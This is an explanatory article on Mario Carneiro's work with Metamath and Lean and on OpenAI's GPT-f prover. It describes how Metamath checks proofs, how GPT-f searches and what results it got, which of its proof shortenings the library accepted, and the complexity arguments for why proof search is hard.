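# Mario Carneiro on machine-learning theorem provers, from GPT-f on Metamath to Lean

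## Metamath, its proof library and Mario Carneiro

Mario Carneiro is a logician who develops proof assistants, mainly Metamath and Lean. People use these programs to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In 2020 OpenAI trained a language model, GPT-f, to find proofs in Metamath. Polu and Sutskever reported in *Generative Language Modeling For Automated Theorem Proving* that the main Metamath library had accepted some of GPT-f's short new proofs. Carneiro answered technical questions for the GPT-f team, and he has since written about why proof search is hard and about later provers. He assumes in these remarks that the reader knows how a Metamath proof works.

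### How Metamath checks a proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as a proof "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math" and of the basic rules of logic. A person could in theory do the checking by hand, but there are too many steps in practice, so software does it.

Metamath is a language for writing proofs out in full. It dates from 1992, and Norman Megill designed it to have as little built-in logic as possible. Carneiro (2014), in *Conversion of HOL Light proofs into Metamath*, describes a core with a single rule of inference, direct substitution. The user supplies everything else in a file, including the axioms of set theory and the grammar of formulas.

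Substitution means replacing a variable with the same expression everywhere it occurs. For example, substituting 5 for a and 3 for b in a + b = b + a gives 5 + 3 = 3 + 5. Each step of a Metamath proof cites an earlier axiom or theorem and substitutes expressions for its variables. Metamath's own introduction uses a step from the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 as an example. The step cites the theorem oveq2i: if A = B, then (C F A) = (C F B), where F stands for an operation. Substituting 2 for A, 1 + 1 for B, 2 for C and the plus sign for F turns the hypothesis into 2 = 1 + 1, which the previous step supplies, and the conclusion into 2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1). The step is valid if the strings match symbol for symbol, which can be checked without knowing what "2" or "+" means.

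Two restrictions keep substitution sound. Every variable has a type, and the proof must show that the expression substituted for it is a legal expression of that type, so a formula variable can only be replaced by a formula. Some axioms also have distinct variable conditions, which forbid replacing certain pairs of variables with expressions that share a variable. Theorems inherit these conditions from the axioms their proofs rely on.

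A stored Metamath proof gives its substitutions explicitly, so the kernel, the program that checks finished proofs, only has to substitute and compare, without inferring which expression the writer meant. Metamath kernels are therefore short and fast. In *Metamath and Metamath Zero*, Carneiro (2023) counted 19 of them, written in languages from C to Lean, and reported that the classic one checks the whole main library in 8 seconds and an optimized one in 0.9 seconds.

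### Finding a step

The usual way to find a proof is to work backwards from the goal, the statement one wants to prove. Jason Rute explained this to Lean users on 15 September 2020, using the goal 3 + 2 = 5 as an example, in the chat thread *GPT-f paper*, which Polu (2020) had opened.

A proof of 3 + 2 = 5 can use the theorem "if A = B and B = C, then A = C". The theorem's conclusion must match the goal exactly, so A must be 3 + 2 and C must be 5. Finding the substitutions that make two expressions identical is called unification, and a computer does it fast. But B does not appear in the conclusion, so matching the goal does not determine it. B is called an unbound term, and the person or program writing the proof has to choose an expression for it.

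Once B is fixed, the two hypotheses become new goals. Rute's choice was B = 4 + 1, which gives

- 3 + 2 = 4 + 1
- 4 + 1 = 5

The second goal comes straight from the library's definition of 5. The first takes only routine steps: write 2 as 1 + 1, regroup 3 + (1 + 1) as (3 + 1) + 1, and replace 3 + 1 by 4. Had he chosen B = 7, the step would still have been legal, but the new goals would have been 3 + 2 = 7 and 7 = 5, which are false. With B = 3 + 2, the first goal is trivial and the second is the one he started from. The kernel accepts the step in all three cases because it only checks that the substitution is correct. According to Metamath's introduction, the people who wrote the 2 + 2 = 4 proof found good choices by making "intelligent guesses, that were then verified to work".

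Modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from P and "P implies Q", leaves even more to choose. The library has it as an axiom labeled ax-mp. When the rule is applied backwards to a goal Q, P can be any formula. To prove 3 + 2 = 5 this way, one must first pick P, then prove P and prove that P implies 3 + 2 = 5.

### The library and its shorter proofs

The main Metamath library, set.mm, builds ordinary mathematics, including number theory, analysis, algebra and topology, from the axioms of classical logic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. By Metamath's count, it had over 26,000 proofs in its main sections by late 2025, and over 41,000 including the "mathboxes", where contributors develop their own topics. In *Deep Learning powered proof shortening*, Stanislas Polu (2020), who led the GPT-f work, had run OpenAI's models on about 1,000 proofs and expected about 45 times as many shortenings from the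 rest, which suggests that the library had roughly 40,000 proofs in 2020.

Contributors to set.mm treat a shorter proof as an improvement and replace the old one with it, as they did long before OpenAI arrived. Norm Megill (2019), in *'minimize_with' command in metamath.exe*, encouraged but did not require people to minimize their proofs before submitting them. The minimize_with command automates part of this work, and a script applied it to the library in bulk. There is always something left to shorten, partly because the library grows. Jim Kingdon, a contributor, noticed that the proof of the theorem negdii could have used another theorem, negdi, but did not, perhaps because the proof was written before negdi existed.

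A shorter proof can use an extra axiom, which makes the theorem rest on stronger assumptions. The Metamath program has a command, "show trace_back", that lists every axiom a proof depends on, directly or through the theorems it cites. When Polu offered the first machine-made shortenings in March 2020, a contributor named Benoît immediately asked whether they added axioms, then told him how to check. David A. Wheeler, another contributor, wrote in the same thread that the shortest proof usually wins, provided it adds no axioms.

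Wheeler spelled out the rules in July 2020, after Polu (2020) had posted a larger batch in *More proof shortenings from OpenAI's models*. A theorem's main proof should normally never gain an axiom, and contributors should try to remove axioms from it, especially the axiom of choice. A much shorter proof that needs more axioms can be added alongside the main one, under a name ending in ALT. Longer proofs are normally removed unless they demonstrate something important, and whoever makes a significant shortening gets credit in the entry. The replaced proof often stays available for a while under a name ending in OLD. According to the Metamath site, these copies are usually removed after a year.

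Two further checks came up in that July thread. A shortened proof may need an extra distinct variable condition, so that it proves a weaker theorem and cannot replace the original. It may also cite a statement tagged "New usage is discouraged". Megill explained the tag using the complex numbers as an example. The library first constructs them out of sets and proves their basic properties, then restates those properties as axioms so that later theorems do not depend on the details of the construction. A later proof that uses the construction directly undoes that separation, even if it is shorter and correct.

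### Carneiro's work on Metamath and Lean

Carneiro (2021) recounts in *Mathematics in the Computer* that he found Metamath through a random internet search while reading a textbook on axiomatic set theory as an undergraduate at Ohio State University. Metamath's contributors had already formalized half the book, but some material on cofinality was missing, and he thought he could help. He has worked on formal proofs since 2013, at first as a hobby, which he continued while working as an Android developer.

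Carneiro's hobby work became a large part of the Metamath library. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk keeps a list of 100 well-known theorems that people use to compare proof assistants. According to Carneiro's slides of February 2023, Metamath had 74 of them, and he had proved 37. The MaRDI portal's list of his publications, *Mario Carneiro*, includes a paper on his formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem. He also created iset.mm, a sister library that does without the law of excluded middle ("P or not P") but keeps ax-mp. His *Intuitionistic Logic Proof Explorer* presents this library. He became the maintainer of mmj2, a program for writing Metamath proofs.

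Carneiro's 2014 paper on HOL Light is an early attempt to let Metamath benefit from another system's automation. HOL Light is a proof assistant with a different logic and much stronger tools for finding proofs. Carneiro points out that its users store instructions for searching for a derivation, while Metamath needs the derivation itself. He therefore starts from OpenTheory, an exchange format that records the derivations. The method first rewrites each inference in Metamath's style, in a new database called hol.mm. This takes several steps wherever HOL's kernel would rename variables automatically. The method then builds a model of HOL's logic inside set theory, with types as sets and functions as sets of ordered pairs, so that the theorems carry over to set.mm. The model also shows that HOL Light is consistent if Metamath's set theory is. Carneiro offered the algorithm as a roadmap for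 a later implementation rather than a finished transfer of the HOL Light library.

Megill suggested that Carneiro submit work to a conference. At a conference Carneiro met Leonardo de Moura, the author of Lean, who put him in touch with Jeremy Avigad at Carnegie Mellon University, later his doctoral adviser. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, and its main library is mathlib. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes it as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Lean users usually prove theorems with tactics, small programs that each build part of the proof and turn a goal into simpler ones. Metamath's only kind of step is applying a library theorem, which is one tactic among many in Lean.

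Carneiro wrote a lot of mathlib, and listed himself as a maintainer of Lean 3 in 2021 and also of mathlib for Lean 4 in 2023, but he did not drop Metamath. In his 2021 slides he credited Lean with a great user experience and far more institutional support, but also said that set.mm compiles about 1,000 times faster than mathlib and called a Metamath kernel "a weekend project". He has also moved proofs between the two systems. In January 2020 a member of the Metamath mailing list passed on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's impressions of a talk, according to which Carneiro had pressed a button and turned a Metamath proof of Dirichlet's theorem into a Lean proof that no human could follow. Carneiro (2020) replied in good humour that he had actually had to skip the live demonstration of his new system.

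That system was Metamath Zero, which Carneiro (2019) presents in *Metamath Zero* as a verifier with a simple logic that still runs efficiently. It responds to the concern that a kernel is itself a program and may contain bugs, which makes a formal proof of its correctness desirable. Metamath Zero became his doctoral thesis. Carneiro (2022) announced in *Metamath Zero dissertation defense* that his committee included Hales and John Harrison, the author of HOL Light. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon in early 2023. Chalmers' *Mario Carneiro*, his 2026 staff page at the Swedish university, lists him as a postdoc in computing science, and Chalmers' research pages place him in its formal methods group.

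### Where his comments are

Carneiro did not post in the March 2020 thread about GPT-f's first proof shortenings, the July thread about the larger batch, or the September mailing-list discussion of *GPT-f paper*, the post in which Polu (2020) announced the paper to the Metamath community. Wheeler and other contributors expressed the enthusiasm in those threads. The paper's acknowledgements thank Carneiro for "precious help on a wide variety of technical questions".

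Carneiro's own comments begin in the Lean chat thread, between 4 and 19 October 2020, where outsiders were asking how to rebuild parts of GPT-f. He explained unification and Metamath's grammar to them. He also said that mmj2 compares every open goal with the whole library whenever the user does anything, and that it does this fast enough to run constantly in the background.

The longest of these posts concerns parsing, the conversion of a string of symbols into a tree. In set.mm, { ⟨x, y⟩ } is the set whose only member is one ordered pair, while { ⟨x, y⟩ | φ } is the collection of all pairs for which φ holds. Because the two begin identically, a simple parser that reads from left to right must classify x before it reaches the symbol that shows which expression it is reading. Carneiro's method combines grammar rules in advance so that the parser can classify x later. Carneiro had told Joe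 Palermo, one of those asking, that he had described this algorithm to Polu. Polu confirmed that OpenAI had built a parser of that general kind, though it backtracked when a reading failed and differed somewhat from the one in mmj2. This is the most specific evidence of the help mentioned in the acknowledgements. None of the October posts contains an assessment of GPT-f as a prover.

Carneiro explained why the search is hard on 9 June 2021, when he answered a long list of questions that Jon P (2021) had posted to the Metamath mailing list that day in *Some questions about AI’s which can generate proofs*. One of his February 2023 slides recommends Metamath for machine learning. He writes that its proofs are simply trees of theorem applications, that set.mm offers a large body of human-made mathematics for training and testing, and that checking is so fast that the bottleneck is usually the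 prover or the training.

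## How GPT-f found proofs and what the library accepted

GPT-f consists of a language model, a search program and a Metamath kernel. Polu and Sutskever chose Metamath partly because checking is fast and partly because a goal and the list of theorems proved so far completely describe the state of a proof. The model therefore needs only the current goal as input. But Metamath has no high-level tactics, so proofs that add two integers of up to nine digits took 48 steps on average, where other systems usually need one.

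### One step of the search

The model is a transformer, the same kind of neural network as GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it continues a given piece of text. OpenAI trained it on lines containing the word GOAL, a statement, the word PROOFSTEP and the step that a known proof applies to that statement. During a search, the program supplies everything up to and including PROOFSTEP, and the model writes the step.

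For the goal 3 + 2 = 5, a useful continuation consists of the transitivity theorem and an expression for each of its variables, including 4 + 1 for the unbound term. The model writes out the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion instead of its label. Polu told Lean users that this helped learning a lot, probably because theorems and substitutions then look more alike as text.

The program checks each proposed step in three ways:

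1. It looks up the theorem's statement in a hash table, which finds exact matches without going through the whole library. Only theorems that come before the one to be proved are allowed.
2. It parses the substituted expressions to make sure that Metamath's grammar permits them.
3. It carries out the substitutions and compares the resulting conclusion with the goal.

The kernel rejects any step that fails one of these checks, so the step never enters the search. This includes steps that use a true and useful statement missing from set.mm. Polu said that OpenAI was experimenting with keeping such statements as conjectures and trying to prove them, but the paper's results do not include those experiments.

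When a step passes, the theorem's hypotheses become new goals. The program samples 32 steps for each goal and keeps all the valid ones, so the search branches into a tree. In the standard test, it expanded 128 goals per attempt and made four attempts at each theorem, starting from scratch each time.

The program also has to decide which goal to expand next. At first it ranked goals by how probable the model had considered the steps leading to them. Every extra step lowers that probability, so the search tended to spread out over shallow goals before going deeper. OpenAI then replaced this ranking with a learned value function. It ran searches on the training theorems, labeled every goal that came up as proved or not proved, and trained the same model to predict the label. Let f(g) be the predicted probability that the search can prove goal g. A step is only useful if all of its new goals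 can be proved, so the value of a goal is a product:

V(g) = ∏ f(g′), taken over all goals g′ that came from the same step, including g itself.

For example, if a step produces three goals with estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, each gets their product, 0.36, as its value, so one doubtful goal also delays the other two. OpenAI repeated the cycle of searching, labeling and retraining twice, each time adding the newly found proofs to the training data.

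In one of the paper's examples, the model chooses unbound terms while proving nn0onn0ex, which states that if n and (n + 1)/2 are nonnegative integers, then n = 2m + 1 for some nonnegative integer m. The first step applies a theorem which says that P implies S if P implies Q, P implies R, and Q and R together imply S. The goal determines P and S, but not Q and R. The model filled in Q with the statement that (n − 1)/2 is a nonnegative integer and R with the equation n = 2 · (n − 1)/2 + 1, which together supply (n − 1)/2 as the required m. Polu and Sutskever call such expressions "exogenous terms" and write that generating them is exactly what motivated the work. In a second example, the model's choice follows the wording of a library theorem, elnn0z, which it had memorized.

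### Training and results

The training data came from about 38,000 theorems and contained about 3 million proof steps. OpenAI set aside two random samples of about 1,000 theorems each, one for comparing versions of the prover (the validation set) and one for a single final test. The previous best system, MetaGen-IL by Mingzhe Wang and Jia Deng, used three separate small networks to choose theorems, write substitutions and rate goals.

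| Prover | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| MetaGen-IL | 21.16% |
| GPT-f, 160 million parameters, no pretraining | 28.96% |
| GPT-f, 774 million parameters, no pretraining | 31.58% |
| The same size, pretrained on web text and mathematics | 42.56% |
| With the learned value function | 47.21% |
| With more and longer searches | 56.50% |

The GPT-f figures in the table are for the validation set. On the final test, the best version proved 56.22%.

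Pretraining, which means training on other text before the Metamath proofs, made the largest difference. General web text alone raised the share of theorems the larger model proved from 31.58% to 39.61%. Adding program code raised it to 41.55%, and adding code, mathematics papers and Math StackExchange questions raised it to 42.56%. Polu and Sutskever take the gap between the last two results as a hint that the model learned more than syntax, but the gap is only about ten theorems, which is weak evidence. Size mattered less, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the one with 774 million.

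The last row of the table reflects more computation at test time. OpenAI raised the attempts per theorem from 4 to 32 and the goals expanded per attempt from 128 to 256. With 32 samples per goal, that allows up to 262,144 proposed steps for a single theorem. Each doubling of the attempts still added two to five percentage points.

OpenAI also generated proofs for arithmetic and simple algebra to make up for the missing tactics. Training on 100 generated addition proofs, along with examples of other kinds, raised the larger model's success rate on new nine-digit additions from 12% to 76%. OpenAI kept generated proofs to about 1% of the training data because at 5% they hurt performance on ordinary theorems. Polu explained to Wheeler that the generated proofs were too unlike the rest of set.mm.

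GPT-f was expensive for 2020. Testing the larger model once on the validation set took about 1,000 GPU hours, and one round of searches over the training theorems took about 20,000. Jason Rute estimated that such a round cost about $20,000. Polu accepted the number of hours but pointed out that training the model took only 500 to 1,000. Christian Szegedy, who worked on a rival prover for HOL Light, wrote in the same thread that his group had tried a similar design early in the year. The results seemed comparable to their existing method's, but the cost was too high to justify.

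### Carneiro's parser

The second of the three checks needs a parser, and the parsing method that Carneiro described to Polu is older than GPT-f. In *On the KLR parser* (April 2017), Mascellani asked about the claim, in a set.mm comment, that this method can show that the library's grammar is unambiguous. Carneiro replied that he had developed the method as a variant of the standard LR parser, which reads a string from left to right.

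Four grammar rules matter in Carneiro's comparison of { ⟨x, y⟩ } with { ⟨x, y⟩ | φ }. "Class" is Metamath's general term for a set-like expression.

- A variable such as x is also a class.
- ⟨class, class⟩ is a class.
- { class } is a class.
- { ⟨variable, variable⟩ | formula } is a class.

In the first expression x must be a class, and in the second it must be a variable. Common parsing tools always leave x as a variable, so they wrongly reject { ⟨x, y⟩ }. Carneiro's method merges the first two rules into a new one, ⟨variable, class⟩, so that x can stay a variable in both cases. The same problem comes up at y, where another merger gives ⟨variable, variable⟩, and again after the closing angle bracket, where merging with the rule for braces gives { ⟨variable, variable⟩ }. The next symbol, either } or |, then shows which expression it is. Each merged rule records the original rules it combines,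 so the final tree is the one the original grammar would give. For set.mm, the most complicated merged rules combine five original ones.

mmj2 does this work once, when it builds the parser. OpenAI's backtracking parser skips the merging, and Polu said Metamath's grammar needed only limited backtracking in practice. OpenAI's kernel also used its parse trees to write finished proofs in Metamath's format, so an independent kernel could check them.

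The paper credits Szymon Sidor, Jakub Pachocki and three others, not Carneiro, with inspiring many of its ideas.

### The shortened proofs

OpenAI found the first shortened proofs while testing its prover. Polu said in March 2020 that OpenAI had been running it on about 1,000 theorems held back from training and had noticed that some of its proofs were shorter than the library's. The prover received only the theorems' statements, so it was not editing the existing proofs. By September, OpenAI had contributed 23 shortened proofs through two pull requests (proposed changes to the library's files).

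Alexander van der Vekens looked at four that replaced his own proofs and counted the essential steps:

| Theorem | Old proof | New proof | Library theorem behind most of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| opabbrex | 12 | 7 | ssopab2 |
| 2eluzge0 | 5 | 3 | nn0uz |
| elfz0add | 16 | 10 | uzaddcl |
| elfzmlbm | 33 | 16 | lesub1dd |

In each of the four cases, Carneiro wrote, the proof became shorter mostly because of a single library theorem. He had written the old proofs in his first year with Metamath, when he lacked experience. Still, contributors had recently run their own automatic shortening over the whole library without finding these improvements. The model did better in these cases mainly because it picked a suitable theorem out of tens of thousands.

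Some of the new proofs took a different approach. Richard Penner described the change to the proof of intss, the theorem that if A is a subclass of B, then the intersection of B is a subclass of the intersection of A. The old proof had ten steps and used the elements of A and B. The new one had five and used statements of the form "for all x in A", which Penner found more symmetric and easier to translate.

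The model's proofs were not always the shortest. A day after the announcement, Benoît found a 45-byte proof of the theorem ra4, compared with 67 bytes for the model's. The model had applied the theorem r19.21t and then needed modus ponens to finish. Benoît avoided that extra step by using the closely related r19.21. He also suggested that the model try two theorems, mideulem and midexlem, because their proofs contained many small routine steps of the kind it seemed good at removing. The prover failed on both. Polu had expected it to fail on midexlem because of its length. The proof of mideulem relies on opphllem, a theorem hardly used elsewhere. Unless the model wrote out the exact statement of opphllem, it would in effect have to prove that theorem too, which it could not do.

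Klooster (2020), in *Why would proof shortening be useful?*, had worried that automatically shortened proofs would be correct but would not help a reader understand anything. Carneiro replied that same week, on 27 March, in a separate thread. He wrote that proofs from machine learning were "extremely unlikely" to be harder to understand than the originals, because machine learning "thinks like a human" in some respects and picks up heuristics and styles even when they are not optimal. He expected bad short proofs to come from exhaustive search instead, and gave an existing set.mm proof, now labeled dfbi1ALT, as an example. He did not say how strong a prover the model was. The readers who reported back agreed with him about readability. Megill found the new proof of 2exp6 much easier to read, and Wheeler found the new proof of elfzmlbm quite readable.

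The larger batch in July needed more sorting. Polu posted only proofs that were at most half as long as the originals, and left it to the community to pick out the useful ones. The most dramatic reduction was in the proof of dvtanlem, which went from 247 steps to 14. Others were unusable. The new proofs of elsb4 and reuan needed extra distinct variable conditions, and the one for suppss2f relied on an obsolete theorem. Van der Vekens added seven of the proofs to the library, including the one for dvtanlem. The batch also helped him find redundant theorems. The short proof of subdir2d showed that the theorem duplicated subdid, and he removed el2fzo after seeing that another theorem could be used instead.

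Polu and Sutskever wrote that, to their knowledge, GPT-f was the first deep learning system to contribute proofs that a formal mathematics community adopted. Wheeler called the claim remarkable because computers had been producing formal proofs for decades. He mentioned the four-color theorem in Coq and an algebraic proof found by the program prover9, but he did not know of a counterexample. Polu replied that the claim covered only deep learning. He said that classical automated provers had "contributed numerous proofs" to other libraries, and he conceded that the distinction was arguably arbitrary. To check the narrower claim, OpenAI had looked for contributions from three other families of learned provers and interviewed six experts.

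### The proof assistant

All of these theorems already had proofs. In July 2020, OpenAI released an online tool for helping people prove theorems that were not yet in the library, which Polu describes in *Introduction to OpenAI’s Proof Assistant for Metamath*. The user entered a goal and could ask the model for possible next steps, each with an estimate of the model's confidence. The user could also choose a theorem and its substitutions by hand, then return to the model for the remaining goals. OpenAI's team formalized more than 200 theorems and exercises this way, including a problem from the 1972 International Mathematical Olympiad. They found that even when the model made a mistake, it had generally picked the right theorem, and a person could often fix the substitution easily.

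Thierry Arnoux reported in Polu's thread, *OpenAI Proof Assistant for Metamath* (2020), that he had used the tool to prove gsummptres. He filled in the first step himself because it was less trivial than the rest, and found the tool's suggestions quite good after that. Polu believed this was the first published proof made with the tool's help. Another user, Jon P, got stuck on a practice problem in basic algebra. Polu solved part of it with the tool, but had to enter or hint at several steps. He said the models were still weak at such problems because set.mm contains few of them.

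The tool could also break conventions that nobody had written into the software. Jon P (2020) reported in *A < B -> A and B are real* that the tool had removed two hypotheses from one of his theorems. The theorem assumed that A and B were extended reals (the reals plus positive and negative infinity) and that A < B. Since set.mm defines "<" only between extended reals, A < B implies the other two assumptions. Van der Vekens thought other theorems could be simplified in the same way. Carneiro replied that contributors deliberately avoided using this fact. He had forgotten why, but thought Megill had made the decision. Stef O'Rear, another contributor, called this one of many reasons to be uncomfortable with Metamath's "pivot to AI". Wheeler answered that people would still decide on the axioms and what was worth proving, and that any convention they wanted to keep should be written so that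 software could enforce it.

Neither the paper nor these discussions report that GPT-f solved an open mathematical problem. Wheeler had hoped in March that the system would move on to statements without a formal proof, and Arnoux had pointed out that set.mm contained several. Polu liked the idea, and added that if a statement could not be proved, the system would search until it ran out of time, so a failed search could not show that a statement was false.

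Polu said in September 2020 that OpenAI had no plan to release the model itself. In April 2023, someone asked whether the proof assistant was still available. Jon P answered that, as far as he had heard, OpenAI had shut it down because too few people used it, and the team had moved on to Lean.

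## Carneiro on why proof search is hard

On 9 June 2021, Carneiro answered questions from Jon P about the size of the search for a proof. Jon P reasoned that if the library has N theorems and a proof takes L steps, there are about N^L sequences of theorems to try. He asked how many of the N theorems apply to a typical goal, and whether enough hardware could find every short proof.

### The branching factor

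The estimate N^L assumes that every theorem applies to every goal. Carneiro agreed that most do not. A theorem that concludes with an equation, for example, is no direct use for a goal of the form "P implies Q". But he gave a lower limit for the branching factor, the number of possible next steps at each point of a search, that holds however specialized most theorems are:

1. Modus ponens applies to any goal Q, because its conclusion is a bare formula variable, and it leaves P open.
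2. Any theorem in the library can therefore serve as P.
3. So a search can bring in any of the N theorems within two steps.
4. With an average of b choices per step, two steps offer b² sequences. Since b² must be at least N, b is at least √N.

To prove 3 + 2 = 5, a program could apply modus ponens using the theorem that there are infinitely many primes as a premise. It would still have to prove that if there are infinitely many primes, then 3 + 2 = 5, which is no easier than the original goal.

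The main library had 40,338 theorems in June 2022, according to *Automated Theorem Proving for Metamath* (Carneiro, Brown and Urban, 2023). If N is rounded to 40,000, each step has at least 200 choices, so there are at least 200^15, or about 3 × 10^34, paths of 15 steps. A machine that tried a trillion paths per second would need about a million billion years to try that many. Jon P's formula would give about 10^69 paths.

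Carneiro's limit counts legal steps, so it describes a search that doesn't favor some steps over others. Most of these steps are as pointless as the detour through the primes, and a program that tried modus ponens last would avoid many of them. Jon P also pointed out that a provable statement has many proofs, and a search can stop at the first one it finds. But the limit is too low in one respect, because it counts each theorem as a single choice even though the search can substitute different expressions for the theorem's variables.

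Carneiro, Brown and Urban later tested how a large choice of theorems affects a working prover. They gave Vampire, a classical automated prover, 60 seconds for each of 40,556 problems made from the library. Vampire solved 21,123 when given only the premises used in the human proof, and at most 8,509 when given everything earlier in the library. These figures show that irrelevant theorems make proofs harder to find, but they do not measure √N, because Vampire follows its own logical rules instead of taking Metamath steps.

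### Checking every proof up to a given length

Jon P was right that a program with unlimited hardware would find every short proof. Carneiro explained that a proof of length L is a string of symbols, and there are only finitely many strings of that length, so a program can check them all.

Carneiro corrected Jon P's claim that deciding whether a statement has a proof of fewer than L steps is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Carneiro replied that the claim holds only if the question gives L in unary, which means writing 1,000,000 as a million marks. The question is then at least as long as the proof, so reading the proof counts as quick. In ordinary notation, 1,000,000 takes seven digits, and the proof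 can be exponentially longer than the question. Because checking time is measured against the question's length, the same search problem then belongs to NEXPTIME, a much larger class that allows exponential time for checking a solution.

The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) use results from computability and complexity theory to argue that discovering proofs is inherently difficult. These results concern the worst cases and don't show how hard the theorems in a human-made library are. They are therefore consistent with GPT-f proving more than half of its test theorems.

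### Fifteen steps or twenty-one

Carneiro wrote that, in practice, brute force stops being feasible "above about 15 steps or so". His example was a Metamath list of the shortest known proofs of the propositional theorems in Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic, *Principia Mathematica*. People had used brute force for parts of the list, but he wrote that it "runs out of steam" before the end.

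Norman Megill corrected him a little over two hours later. Around 1990 Megill had generated every proof of up to 21 steps for this list, using a BASIC program that ran for several days on a VAX computer. The listed proofs up to that length are therefore the shortest possible.

The list uses a very small system with three axioms, numbered 1 to 3, and one rule, D, which combines modus ponens with unification. D23 applies axiom 2 to axiom 3 and is a valid proof. D32 is not, because axiom 3 needs a premise of the form "not P implies not Q", and no substitution gives axiom 2 that form. A proof that uses D d times contains d + 1 axioms, so it has 2d + 1 steps. According to Megill, the number of candidates is

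C(d) × 3^(d+1),

where C(d) is the Catalan number, which counts the ways to nest d uses of a rule with two inputs. With two uses there are two arrangements, DDxyz and DxDyz. Each has three places for an axiom and so 27 ways to fill them, which makes 54 candidates.

| Steps | Uses of D | Arrangements | Choices of axioms | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 27 | 54 |
| 15 | 7 | 429 | 6,561 | 2.8 million |
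| 21 | 10 | 16,796 | 177,147 | 3.0 billion |
| 29 | 14 | 2,674,440 | 14,348,907 | 38 trillion |

Many of the three billion candidates at 21 steps fail early, as D32 does. Megill's program also worked forwards, building proofs from the axioms and then determining what they proved, so it never had to guess a P. A backward search of set.mm with 200 choices per step reaches three billion paths after little more than four steps. Carneiro's figure of 15 was therefore too low for the list he named and far too high for set.mm.

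He was right, though, that the method stops working before the end of the list. In *My contribution to Metamath's mmsolitaire project*, Discher (2022) announced 17 shorter proofs, the longest of which still had 1,883 steps. Discher had searched all proofs of up to 29 steps on a home computer. He kept only one proof per conclusion and dropped any conclusion that was a special case of another with an equally short proof. This left 25.6 million candidates of length 29 instead of 38 trillion. Generating them took less than an hour, but removing the special cases took almost 18 days.

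Memory became the main obstacle after that. Discher (2023), in *An exhaustive generator for the mmsolitaire project*, reported reaching 33 steps, and two months later he reached 37 on a university machine with about a terabyte of memory. Discher's page for the program, xamidi's *pmGenerator*, now lists a collection of proofs up to 39 steps that took almost 1,800 gigabytes of memory to generate. At these lengths, every two extra steps multiply the number of new proofs by about 3.7.

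Discher's first 17 improvements to the long proofs used short proofs from the exhaustive search as building blocks. More recently, he has relied on programs that compress known proofs. Discher (2026) reports in *Application for a Computing Time Project on the RWTH Compute Cluster* that the total length of the proofs in a related challenge fell from 22,561 steps to 18,547 in a year. The best known lower bound for that total is 3,913, so nobody knows how much shorter the proofs could get.

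### Carneiro's ways of shrinking the search

Carneiro told Jon P that neural networks learn heuristics for how promising a goal looks. A search guided by such a heuristic rejects "silly things like applying ax-mp many times in a row" because they produce too many goals. GPT-f's value function does this because every doubtful extra goal lowers the value of a step. The model also narrows the choice of steps before the value function scores them. GPT-f proved 47% of the validation theorems with at most 4,096 proposals in each of four attempts, so the model must have ruled out nearly all of the useless steps that Carneiro counted.

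Larger steps also help. Carneiro wrote that most provers search a tree, but its branches can be tactics instead of single substitutions. He conceded that searching over tactics may miss some proofs and may not find the shortest one, but it removes much of the excess branching.

He also wanted provers to add new theorems to the library and use them to compress later proofs. If adding a theorem counts as a step, the number of paths rises from N^L to roughly (N + L)^L. For 40,000 theorems and 15 steps, that is an increase of only about 0.6%. He modeled this idea on DreamCoder, a system that learns to write programs and builds up a library of reusable parts as it goes. Two weeks earlier, Polu had written that GPT-f would resemble DreamCoder if it stated conjectures during a search and then tried to prove them.

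The 2023 paper contains an extreme case of a missing lemma. The classical prover Prover9 found a 674-line proof of mercolem6, a theorem of propositional logic, in which it proved a lemma once and applied it many times with different substitutions. The program that translated the proof into Metamath had to produce a single proof without separate lemmas, so it repeated the lemma's long proof at each use. The result had 5,660,830 lines, more than seven times as many as the whole of set.mm. Carneiro and colleagues still decided against extracting lemmas automatically, because such cases are extremely rare and the drawbacks of most narrow lemmas outweigh the savings.

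Rawson, Wernhard and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Lemmas* on problems that use the same D rule as Megill's list. Their system learned to generate useful lemmas for existing provers. It improved several of those provers and solved a problem that no system had managed for twenty years.

### What unification can and cannot supply

Carneiro's last suggestion was to have the network name only a theorem and to use unification to find the substitutions. He had explained in October 2020 why this takes little computation. Metamath needs only first-order unification, in which each unknown stands for an expression, and a fast algorithm solves every case. Lean sometimes needs higher-order unification, in which an unknown can be a function, and no algorithm can solve this in general. For instance, if F(2) has to be 2 + 2, F(x) could be x + x, x + 2, 2 + x or the constant 2 + 2.

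Finding a theorem that fits the goal is also fast. Carneiro compared the task to what simp does, a Lean tactic that looks for library lemmas to simplify an expression. He recommended a discrimination tree, an index that groups theorems by the shape of their formulas so that one comparison can rule out a whole group. He added that mmj2 automatically applies every theorem that makes the goal "smaller" in some sense, apart from a few on a blacklist. Modus ponens does not qualify, because it creates the goal "P implies Q", which contains the old goal Q.

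The work grows when a program must also find earlier lines of the proof to serve as a theorem's hypotheses. Bruder (2025), in *Question about mmj2 style unifiers*, asked how existing tools do this so quickly, and learned that they use "a smart brute force". Matthew House explained that, in the worst case, the work is proportional to the number of theorems multiplied by L^h, where L is the number of earlier lines and h is the number of hypotheses. With 1,500 lines and three hypotheses, that is over three billion combinations for one theorem. In practice, a program can usually rule out a theorem immediately because its conclusion doesn't match, and the hypotheses fit few lines. The developer of Yamma, a newer Metamath proof assistant, regularly tests it on a proof of more than 1,500 steps and had not yet found a case it couldn't handle.

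Polu replied to Carneiro on 10 June 2021 that unification with the goal does not supply unbound terms, such as P in modus ponens. A prover can discard all steps that need such terms, but Polu presumed that this would make proofs enormously long. If it keeps those steps, it faces a "prohibitively huge" number of possible expressions at a single step. GPT-f avoided this by searching only steps the model proposed, and Polu repeated that generating unbound terms was "a core motivation of GPT-f". The thread ended without a reply from Carneiro.

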